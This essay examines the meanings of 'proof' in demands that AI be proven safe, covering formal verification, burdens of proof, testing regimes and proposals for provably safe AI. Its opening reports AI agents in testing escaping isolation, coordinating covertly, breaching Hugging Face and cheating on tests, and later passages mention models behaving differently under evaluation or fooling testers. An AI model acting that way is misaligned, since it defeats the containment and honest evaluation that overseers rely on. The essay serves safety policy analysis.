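# What "prove it is safe" means for AI: mathematical proof, legal burden and evidence from testing

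## Three things "prove it is safe" can mean

When people demand that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) "prove" their systems safe, they can mean three different things. They may want a mathematical proof that a system will never do certain things. They may want a legal rule under which the developer loses if the question of safety stays open. Or they may want test results that satisfy an official, like those a drug company submits before it may sell a new medicine. They often don't say which they mean, although the meaning determines what a developer would have to do and whether any developer could do it.

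The demand usually comes with one of two policies, a pause or a licence. A pause halts some part of AI development, such as training more capable models, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A licence is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it trains or releases a model. Proof of safety can be the condition for ending a pause or for granting a licence. Versions of the phrase "until developers prove it is safe" also appear in opinion polls and open letters.

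### The events behind the demand

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, meaning they could act on a computer as well as write text, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round that restriction, traded messages on an improvised board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A main cause was that agents were trying to cheat on the tests. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The breach is good evidence that a leading developer can wrongly believe it has isolated its agents, but we can't infer much from it about OpenAI's public products,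 which have stronger safeguards than OpenAI used in the tests.

On September 3 the US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) described the breach for a general audience in *Pause AI Development NOW* and called for a pause. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. According to The Indian Express's *Let AI safety catch up*, the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him and President Trump dismissed the risks. On November 30, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei asked for a government power to halt development temporarily and said that Anthropic would delay work on a new model by at least six weeks. He still rejects a general pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both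 infeasible and undesirable".

### Two demands from 2026

In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times that autumn, Asma R Shora, a visiting fellow at the University of Cambridge, argues that AI companies must supply "verifiable, empirical evidence" that their safety controls work. Shora considers rules alone insufficient because developers train models by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and some models learn to collect the reward in ways nobody intended. Shora therefore wants continuous auditing, deadlines for reporting incidents, disclosure of near-misses, and more research into what models tend to do as distinct from what they can do. These measures all concern observation. Shora does not ask for a mathematical proof, and one offered in place of test data would not meet the demand.

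*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong Ting, 2026) uses "proof" to mean several things. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes Cold War arms control as the model. Rival states relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections rather than waiting until they trusted each other. For AI, Dong proposes three kinds of check.

- Third parties would run replicable tests of a model's most troubling capabilities before release, including its capacity to write attack code and to deceive.
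- Mathematical proof would sometimes settle whether a piece of code written by a model does what the model claims it does.
- Cryptographic methods would show an outsider which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, without revealing the model's inner workings or its data.

These checks support different conclusions. A replicable test shows how a model behaved under the test's conditions. Dong concedes that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and therefore wants checking to continue after release. The mathematical check applies to code that a model has written, which is a much smaller object than the model. A proof that a sorting program sorts every list correctly doesn't show what the model that wrote it will do with the next request. A cryptographic record can establish beyond reasonable dispute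 that an agent opened a certain file at a certain time, but somebody still has to judge whether opening it was dangerous.

The contrast in the title connects the items on Dong's list. "Proof" there means anything that lets an outsider avoid relying on a developer's good will. That is a sensible aim for two governments that distrust each other, but it does not yet specify what a developer should hand over.

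### The three senses

A mathematical proof shows by deduction that a statement must be true if its stated assumptions are true. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even. Any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is also twice a whole number. This covers every pair of even numbers, so nobody needs to try further examples. For an AI system, the statement would have to specify what the system must or must not do, and the assumptions would have to describe the system and the setting in which it runs.

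The burden of proof is the rule that determines which party loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries this burden. If the jury is left with reasonable doubt, the accused goes free, even if they committed the crime. The rule lets the court reach a verdict despite the doubt, but it adds no evidence about what happened.

Evidentiary proof is evidence from tests, trials or experience that meets a stated threshold but doesn't give certainty. For example, to get a drug approved, a company tests it on patients under controlled conditions, and a regulator compares the results with what its rules require. Regulators know that some approved drugs will turn out to be harmful, so they keep collecting reports after approval and sometimes withdraw a drug.

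These three meanings can't be ranked by strictness because they are different kinds of things. Mathematical proof is a kind of reasoning, a burden of proof determines who loses when doubt remains, and drug-style approval is a procedure that includes a threshold. A burden of proof is neither strict nor lenient until someone adds a standard of proof, meaning how strongly the decision-maker must be convinced. A legislature could place the burden on developers and ask them only to show that a model is more likely safe than not, which is a mild demand. It could also leave the burden on the government and require near-certainty of danger before officials may act, a standard that would be very hard to meet.

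A regulator can sometimes learn more from a trial than from a mathematical proof. A few weeks of competent testing might reveal a good deal about whether a program would help someone make a weapon, while even a flawless proof that the program never divides by zero would be irrelevant to that question.

One demand can combine these senses, because they serve different needs. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, proposes that regulators set thresholds for certain risks and that developers be required to present evidence that their activities keep the risks below those thresholds. This places a legal burden of proof on the developer, and it is also proof in the evidentiary sense because the developer has to show evidence that meets a threshold. The evidence could include a mathematical proof about one component, but the proposal doesn't depend on one.

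### Four questions that make a demand precise

*What claim must be shown?* The word "safe" does not specify a claim, and people who use it often want different things shown. Shora wants evidence that safety controls work. *Affirmative safety* concerns the size of certain risks. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, favours slowing down now in his lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), until the security, governance and risk management needed to slow down sharply later are in place. That condition concerns institutions at least as much as models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence (an AI system that would exceed human ability across most or all cognitive tasks) may outstrip people. The company's leaders warn there that even a perfectly aligned system,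 one whose aims match what its makers intended, might be beyond human control. If they are right, a developer could prove that a system is aligned without proving that people can control it.

Shora says the companies must prove safety because they alone hold the models and the records. That is a good reason, but it also shows why their evidence needs an outside check. After the July breach, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but limited them to events between July 7 and July 13, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline starts on May 12, with the first message on the board, and ends on July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. Both events fell outside the investigators' window. Shora adds that the investigators struggled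 to get the full data and could not question the model. To address this, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies with access close to an employee's. A demand for proof therefore has to specify who supplies the evidence, who checks it and who decides whether it is enough, and those may be three different bodies.

*How strongly?* An answer must specify both the level of risk that the decision-maker will tolerate and how confident they must be that the true risk is below that level. A complete demand might be "show with 95% confidence that the chance of a given harm is below one in 100,000 a year" (the figures are only an illustration). Without a required level of confidence, weak evidence could be enough, and a demand for "strong evidence" alone doesn't specify what that evidence must show. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, though the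 right choices can make them very small. But he doesn't put a number on "very small" there, and a company cannot fail a test that has no number or other stated criterion.

The default determines whether a system is released when nobody has met the standard. It often matters more than the wording of the standard, since doubt is normal for new technology. An October essay in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, gives a reason to make the default "not released": insurance and compensation funds suit harms that money can repair afterwards, and money cannot repair a catastrophe. The essay therefore asks for licensing and for testing before deployment. Proposed US laws differ on the default. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent testing before use. Under a bill that Anthropic favours, which Tom's Hardware describes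 in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, officials would have to take evidence of danger to a judge to stop a release.

The same four questions show how much of the two opinion pieces a legislator would still have to write.

| Question | Shora, Hindustan Times | Dong |
|---|---|---|
| What claim must be shown? | That a company's safety controls work. Which harms they must prevent is open. | How a model performs on its most troubling capabilities, and what it did in use. Scientists from several countries would settle the list of capabilities. |
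| By whom? | The AI companies, with auditors who have continuous access. | Third parties run the tests; developers do not keep sole hold of the records. Who must convince whom is open. |
| How strongly? | "Verifiable, empirical evidence", with no threshold. | Tests must be replicable. Mathematical proof can settle some questions about code. Otherwise the required evidence is open. |
| What happens if it is not shown? | Penalties for hiding failures. Nothing stated for failing to show safety. | Open. |

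The bottom row matters for Shora's remark about the onus, because a burden of proof exists only where somebody stands to lose by not meeting it. Under the piece as written, a company that honestly reported that it could not tell whether its controls worked would have hidden nothing, so it would face no penalty and could presumably carry on. Shora names the party that ought to carry the burden but sets no consequence for failing to meet it. A short opinion article can fairly leave that to lawmakers, and developers have been no more exact. OpenAI wrote after the breach that it must keep its safeguards ahead of the risks and slow the growth of capabilities "when needed" to do so. It did not say there how it would measure whether its safeguards were ahead, and unless a law provides otherwise, OpenAI would decide when slowing down was needed.

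### When the word changes in mid-argument

Equivocation differs from vagueness, which leaves a question open. An equivocal argument seems valid only because a word changes meaning between its steps. For example, a driver might reason that parking in this street is free on Sundays, that a free space is one nobody has taken, and that nobody has therefore taken the spaces in this street on Sundays. Both premises are true, but the driver arrives to find the street full. The argument fails because "free" means "without charge" in the first premise and "unoccupied" in the second.

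People on either side of the AI debate can switch between meanings of "prove" in the middle of an argument. An advocate of a pause might say that nobody has proved advanced AI safe, meaning mathematically, then add that companies must prove medicines safe before selling them, and conclude that AI companies are escaping a rule that everyone else obeys. But drug companies do not supply mathematical proofs either. An opponent might say that nobody can prove software this complex safe, also meaning mathematically, and conclude that a law requiring developers to prove safety is a permanent ban. That follows only if the law requires a mathematical proof. If it requires trial results above a threshold, the opponent also has to show that developers could never reach the threshold. There may be a good argument for that, and for the claim that AI companies escape duties that drug companies bear, but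 the speaker still has to make it.

A reader can check an argument for shifts in meaning by replacing "prove" with the same longer phrase at every step. If the argument still holds with "deduce from stated assumptions" throughout, or with "give evidence that meets the threshold" throughout, its form is sound and the remaining dispute is whether its premises are true. Dong's article passes this test. It uses "proof" in several senses, but none of its conclusions depends on treating a cryptographic record as a guarantee of safety, or a checked piece of code as a checked model.

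## What a mathematical proof of safety establishes

In formal verification, engineers prove statements about computer systems. These proofs are as conclusive as the proof that two even numbers have an even sum, but they apply to a mathematical description of the system. Formal verification has four parts.

- The model, *M*, describes the system. It may be the text of a program, the circuit diagram of a chip or the equations of a neural network.
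- The assumptions, *E*, describe the system's surroundings, such as the range of inputs it will receive or what an attacker can do.
- The specification, *S*, states what the system must or must not do.
- The proof deduces *S* from *M* and *E*. Usually a computer checks every step.

The resulting theorem is conditional. If a system behaves as *M* describes, in surroundings that satisfy *E*, it will satisfy *S*. The theorem does not prove that a particular machine in a particular building meets those two conditions, or that *S* covers everything its users care about.

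### A worked example

Neural networks consist largely of multiplication, addition and some simple operation such as ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a very small network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

This equation is *M*. Suppose that *y* sets the speed of a motor that is safe up to a speed of 2. The inputs come from two sensors whose readings lie between 0 and 1. Then *E* is the range of the readings, and *S* is the statement that *y* never exceeds 2.

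One way to prove *S* is interval arithmetic, which follows a range of values through the calculation instead of trying inputs one at a time. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1. The same holds for *x*₂ − *x*₁, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves *S* for infinitely many pairs of inputs, which no finite series of tests could do alone.

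Now suppose the motor is safe only up to 1.5. Interval arithmetic still gives an upper limit of 2, so the proof fails. The motor is still safe, because *y* never exceeds 1, and a regulator would be mistaken to take the failed proof as a sign of danger. The two ReLU terms cannot both be positive at once, but interval arithmetic treats them as if they varied independently. A finer proof splits the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second term is zero and *y* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first term is zero and *y* equals *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. To show danger, someone would have to find a pair of permitted readings that pushed *y* above 1.5, and no such pair exists.

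Splitting into cases takes more computation as the network grows, because each ReLU is either on or off and a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. With 300 ReLUs, that maximum exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, although good tools can rule out most combinations without checking each one.

Suppose one sensor breaks and sends 2.5 while the other sends 0. Then *y* is 2.5 and the motor runs too fast. The theorem is still true, because it covers only readings between 0 and 1.

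### Wrong model, wrong assumptions, wrong specification

The broken sensor violates *E*. People can also be wrong about *M*, as has happened with computer memory. Proofs about software usually treat memory as a set of boxes, each of which keeps its contents until a program writes to it. In ordinary memory chips, each bit is a small electric charge, and the charges sit in tightly packed rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that a program could flip bits in a row it had never touched by reading the neighbouring row many thousands of times in quick succession. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015 researchers at Google used this effect, known as rowhammer, to give an ordinary program full control of a computer. Even with a flawless proof that one program can never alter another program's memory, an attacker could still do so on such a machine,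 because *M* leaves out the interaction between neighbouring rows.

The worked example has a smaller gap of the same kind. It uses real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) describes how manufacturers long disagreed about what to do with a result too small to represent. In one widespread scheme, the computer stored it as zero, so if *Y* and *X* were extremely close, (*Y* − *X*) + *X* came out as *X* instead of *Y*. Such differences are usually harmless, but MacKenzie also describes a tiny numerical error that apparently had fatal consequences. In February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery failed to track an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Investigators pointed to an error of 0.0001 percent in how the radar software represented time.

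Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption system illustrates the other two gaps. The user's public key is a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. A sender turns a message into a number, squares it, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. The user, who knows the primes, can easily find the square root. Rabin proved that anyone who could do this without knowing the primes could also factor *n* to find them.

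The proof is short enough to try with *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11. We start with a number, say 10, and square it to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. We then ask a supposed code-breaker for a number whose square leaves the same remainder. The four numbers below 77 that qualify are 10, 32, 45 and 67. The code-breaker cannot tell that we started with 10, so half the time the answer will be 32 or 45. If it is 45, we subtract 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. If it is 32, subtracting 10 gives 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, the other prime.

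People called systems like this "provably secure". *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what the label leaves out. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. Cryptographers have good reason to assume it is, since many capable people have looked for a fast method and failed, but it is still an assumption and so belongs to *E*.

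The specification was also too weak. Rabin's theorem concerns an attacker who has the public key and an encrypted message. Soon after publication, Ron Rivest, a fellow cryptographer, pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. The user then does the code-breaker's job in Rabin's own argument: the attacker squares 10, gets the user to decrypt the result, 23, and half the time learns the primes. This could also count as a problem with *E*, a wrong assumption about what attackers can do. Either way, users wanted their messages to stay secret from this attacker too, and the theorem didn't cover that.

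A proof can also contain a mistake. MIRI gives the example of a digital signature scheme that its designers published in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later other researchers broke the scheme easily, and the proof turned out to contain an error. Computer checking is a strong defence against such mistakes, but it doesn't address the other three problems, because a checker accepts any valid deduction from whatever *M* and *E* people give it.

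Verification is still useful despite these failures. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Adam Chlipala argues that proving even a modest specification rules out a great deal. Many break-ins rely on a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data, letting an attacker take control of the program. An attacker with that control could make the program violate nearly any specification, so proving only that a route-finding program returns a list of places on the map also shows that it has no such vulnerability. Chlipala concedes that proofs can miss things their models leave out. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, for instance, stole secrets by measuring how long a processor took to do things, which a model without time cannot represent. He proposes adding time to the model and verifying hardware and software together. This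 narrows the gap, but he acknowledges that a proof always rests on something left unverified.

### Fetzer's objection

In the 1980s some computer scientists made much stronger claims for verification. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had called programming an exact science, in which every consequence of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text. In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) replied that this view confused algorithms with programs running on machines. People can prove things conclusively about an algorithm, he argued, because it is a logical structure, like a proof in geometry. But a running program is part of a chain of physical causes, and people learn how physical things behave from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform "is not even a theoretical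 possibility".

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer answered that Hoare's words did amount to such a promise. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee a program's performance.

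Other critics tried to show that the gap between theorem and machine was unimportant or ordinary. The logician Jon Barwise describes several of their replies in his survey of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so nearly like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They regarded verification as a physical science whose purpose is accurate prediction. Dobson and Randell thought that a proof gives a reason to believe a program will run correctly, because it excludes certain kinds of error, but cannot establish that it will.

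Barwise took a middle position that still holds up. He observed that all applied mathematics describes the world through a model, and that in general nobody can prove mathematically that a model fits. Engineers trust theorems about bridges because experience supports the models behind them. He called the failure to distinguish a model from the thing it represents the Fallacy of Identification, and thought that some defenders of verification committed it. But he considered models of computers better than most, because people design computers and know how they work. On this view, Fetzer was right that nobody can prove a running program correct the way one proves a theorem, but he was wrong if he meant that proofs tell us little about running programs.

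Another, much shorter reply to Fetzer's argument is Peter Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety. Ladkin notes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that the specification may be a statement that is true whatever happens. A one-step proof then shows that the program meets it, even when running on a physical machine. This is a clever refutation of "verification is impossible", but the proof would be worthless to anyone who wanted to know whether the program was safe. Readers therefore can't tell what "formally verified" means for a program until they have read the specification.

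John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, draws a more useful distinction in his 1989 draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. He imagines a program that helps an airport control tower. One specification relates the program's outputs to its inputs, for example that it clears an aircraft to land only after detecting that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question. Another specification is that aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors being accurate, radios working, pilots obeying and all aircraft using the system. McCarthy thought that one could prove the second kind of statement too, given a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes, but the result would be only as good as the theory. Most demands that AI be "safe" are of this second kind. They concern what happens to people, which a program's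 text doesn't determine by itself.

### The VIPER dispute

A small British company was trying to sell verification while philosophers argued about what it could show. Most of what follows relies on MacKenzie's account, which is the fullest.

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed the VIPER microprocessor at a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, for use in systems whose failure could kill people. Even this simple chip had too many combinations of inputs and internal states to test them all, so the team wanted to prove the design correct. In 1986 a government advisory council had suggested that such proofs should eventually be compulsory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths.

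A single proof from top to bottom was not possible with the methods of the time, so the team described the chip at four levels and tried to link each level to the next.

| Level | What it describes | How the team and its collaborators linked it to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| A | What each instruction should do | (top level) |
| B | The steps the chip goes through to carry out an instruction | Computer-checked proof |
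| C | The main components and what each should do | Partial computer-checked proof, which its author stopped work on |
| D | The logic gates, in enough detail to make the chip | Simulation and case-by-case checking |

At the end of 1986 the team wrote that it had used formal mathematical methods to prove that VIPER's gate-level design conformed to the specification, but made clear in the same paper that part of the chain of proof was unfinished. Press reports were less careful. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *The Times* said that it could be proved mathematically free of design faults.

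Avra Cohn, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, did the computer-checked work. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reported a proof that the top two levels agreed. Cullyer's proof on paper had taken him three weeks, while Cohn needed six months to set up the mechanical one, which ran to more than a million inference steps. She then tried to link level C to the top and had completed more than seven million steps by May 1988, when she concluded that finishing would take far more work than its research interest justified. She also worried about how people were describing the chip. She pointed out that a "correct" design is one that matches its formal specification. No proof can establish whether the specification matches what the designers wanted, or whether the physical chip matches its gate-level description.

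The developers knew this and had two firms make prototypes by different processes, so that a manufacturing error in one would be unlikely to appear in the other. But they were surprised by a report that NASA had commissioned from Computational Logic, a Texas firm of verification specialists. In it, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt accepted only the link between A and B as a formal proof. To compare C with D, the British team had translated the specification into another language without formally proving the translation correct. Brock and Hunt also said that nobody had proved that the checks covered every possible case. They judged that the team had simulated VIPER intensively and checked it informally, but had not formally verified it. Computational Logic was developing its own verified processor and so might be seen as a rival, but when Cullyer read a draft of the report, he repeatedly wrote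 "agreed" in the margin.

In 1988 Charter Technologies, a small English firm, signed a contract with the ministry to sell and support VIPER's software tools, and bought a licence to part of the technology. Sales were poor, only partly because of doubts about the proof. VIPER was slow, buyers preferred processors whose faults they already knew, and government policy prevented the ministry from requiring its use. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project and one civilian project had adopted the chip. The civilian project was a system for railway crossings in Australia. In July 1990 Windley (1990) circulated a press report that the Australian firm, too, was threatening legal action over alleged misrepresentation.

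Charter went to the High Court in January 1991. It alleged, among other things, that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by claiming a proof. The ministry contested this and asked for £75,000 as security for its legal costs. Charter stopped trading in May and went into liquidation, so the court never heard the case or decided whether VIPER's designers had a proof. No one had found a design fault in the chip.

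If the case had gone ahead, the ministry would have had a respectable defence. Martyn Thomas, the head of a British software company, argued after the case collapsed that if "proof" means only a computer-checked chain of formal steps, most of mathematics is unproven. Mathematicians normally publish arguments that other mathematicians can follow, and leave out the small steps. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had gone further, arguing that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read it, retell it and use it, and that nobody would do that with a million-step verification. Practitioners of formal verification answered that whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on how many people accept it.

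*The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, *Nature*, 1991) concluded that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court would one day have to rule on the question, a prediction he returns to in *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* (1993). He wrote of VIPER that "proof" is "both a seductive word and a dangerous one", and that people need to understand which kinds of argument count as proofs, for whom and in what circumstances. In April 1991 the ministry made a distinction that would have helped Charter. Its new standard for safety-critical defence software defined a formal proof as a sequence of logical steps from axioms, and treated a "rigorous argument" of the kind found in mathematics journals as a weaker assurance.

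MacKenzie's reading explains the part of the dispute that was about the meaning of "proof", but Brock and Hunt's criticism was also about whether the team had finished the work. Even in an informal proof, a mathematician has to explain why the cases considered are the only ones. If the team had no such explanation for the link between C and D, it had not proved that link even by Thomas's more relaxed standard.

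Charter's grievance also shows how commercial pressure affects the use of the word "proven". The buyers relied on headlines, although the researchers had published their caveats. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) argues that markets and regulators unwittingly tempt specialists to claim certainty, and that specialists must resist. A law that let companies sell only "proven" systems would increase that temptation unless it also stated what they had to prove.

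Verification of processors has meanwhile become much more practical. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* describes a proof about CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor design that, like VIPER, works with 32-bit numbers. The proof shows that, for any stream of instructions, the design performs the same memory operations as its formal specification. According to the University of Oxford, the early work began as a third-year undergraduate's project. The claim is narrower and clearer than those made for VIPER, since a buyer can see that it concerns memory operations.

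### What Rice's theorem excludes

People sometimes argue that proof of safety is impossible because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than of their text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

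Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever print the word "attack". For any program *P* that prints nothing, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then prints "attack". The new program would print the word only if *P* finishes, so the checker could tell us whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

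Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a one-line program that just prints "hello" and stops will never print "attack". The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and engineers can write programs in a style that makes them easy to check. People have proved things about particular systems, including CHERIoT-Ibex and the small network above.

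Rice's theorem has even less bearing on a single calculation by a neural network. A network of fixed size with inputs of fixed size always finishes, and on a real computer it has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle one could check them all. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, which the theorem doesn't address. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs for an unlimited time is closer to the general case, but an engineer could still try to prove something about the limits placed on the agent instead of about everything it might do.

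### How large a network can anyone verify?

An early success involved small neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. An experimental version of the ACAS Xu system used 45 of these networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties such as an upper limit on one of a network's outputs whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable for every network as size increases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

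Tools have improved a great deal since. They combine better versions of interval arithmetic with case-splitting and run on the graphics chips used to train networks. By 2025 the test problems in the annual competition for such tools mostly involved networks with thousands to millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A typical property is local robustness, which means that changing the pixels of one particular picture by less than a stated amount never changes the label the network gives it. Other problems concern controllers for simple machines, where the specification might be that a vehicle stays within certain limits.

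Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, about a hundred thousand times as many as a network with a few million, and a year or two of steady progress would not close that gap. The property to be proved is also harder to define. "Small changes to the pixels" of a picture is easy to specify, but nobody has an accepted formula for "this answer would help someone build a weapon", so even with unlimited computing power there would be no *S* to prove. A proof of local robustness also covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. It implies nothing about the next picture, or even that the original label was right.

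Proposals to require proofs of advanced AI therefore often rely on AI to write them. Chlipala explains that a proof assistant, the software in which people write such proofs, contains a small checker that accepts or rejects an argument step by step, regardless of who wrote it. So people could use a proof from an AI system they distrusted, provided they trusted the checker. The complaint by De Millo and his co-authors that nobody will read long verifications is also much weaker, since nobody has to read them. MIRI quotes a 2005 remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten.

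AI could save a lot of money on verification where human labour is the main cost. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system core, needed about 20 person-years, including work on tools, to verify fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Since 2024, AI systems have produced machine-checked solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the same skills apply to proofs about software. If AI can do most of the verification work, that would make it much cheaper to verify the code around a model, such as the software that limits which files an agent can open.

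The saving is less certain for the model itself. A large network has no programmer's plan for the proof to follow. An AI prover might find structure in the network that allows a short proof, but if there is none, it has to check the same enormous number of cases as any other tool. It also can't prove a property that the network lacks.

In either case, a person still has to read the theorem. An AI system that wrote both the specification and the proof could pass the checker with a statement like Ladkin's, which is true of every program. To notice this, the person would have to compare *S* with what they wanted, and *M* and *E* with the machine and the place where it will run.

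## Who asks for mathematical proof, and who does not

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, ask for mathematical proof. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They write that anyone who wants to be sure that AGI never lies, escapes or invents a biological weapon must never run a version that doesn't provably meet those requirements. They also want the law to make suppliers of powerful chips build this rule into the hardware, so that a chip wouldn't run any program without a proof.

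### The case for proof

The best argument from those who ask for mathematical proof is that a valid proof holds however intelligent the system is. Tests and human judgement become easier to defeat as AI improves, because a very capable system might fool its testers, bribe an inspector or fake the results of a trial. It still can't prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.

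People could use a proof without trusting the AI system that wrote it, as with Chlipala's proof assistants. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking it takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of about 300 lines of code that can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics.

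Large neural networks are too hard to verify, so the plan avoids running them in powerful deployed systems.

1. Developers train a neural network, which learns how to do a task.
2. An AI system rewrites what the network has learnt as an ordinary program.
3. An AI system also writes a proof that the program meets a specification set by people, and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The chip checks the proof before it runs the program.

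Step 2 is the most speculative. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a network might need human-level intelligence before it could write out everything it has learned as a program, and that some researchers think this would be too late. They therefore also suggest having the program written by a second AI system that can inspect the first one's parameters.

They also claim that proof is necessary, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a powerful AI system may find. This inference holds for a finite machine with a complete description, because someone could in principle check every state. But nobody has a complete description of the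 world in which an AI system might harm people. A proof may also exist that a given method fails to find. Interval arithmetic could not show that the motor in the earlier example stayed below a speed of 1.5, although the motor always did.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their rule with drug approval, in which a company must "prove" to officials that a medicine meets safety standards. Drug approval is a fair precedent for placing the burden of proof on developers, but not for requiring mathematical proof.

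### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in AI. The design has three parts, which we can illustrate with an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. Here it would relate DNA sequences to disease.
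- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require the risk that an approved sequence has harmful uses to stay below a stated limit.
- The verifier works out whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

The world model lets the specification refer to outcomes as well as outputs. McCarthy's theory of pilots and aeroplanes would have done the same for his control tower.

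A strong guarantee of safety, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, can still allow some chance of failure. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. At level 1, people run whatever tests they think of. At level 4, an automated tool attacks the system and adapts its attacks to the responses. A level 8 verifier can also calculate how much it has not covered when it stops. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is sure to be correct relative to the world model. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which the limit is zero. At level 10, people can also read the proof.

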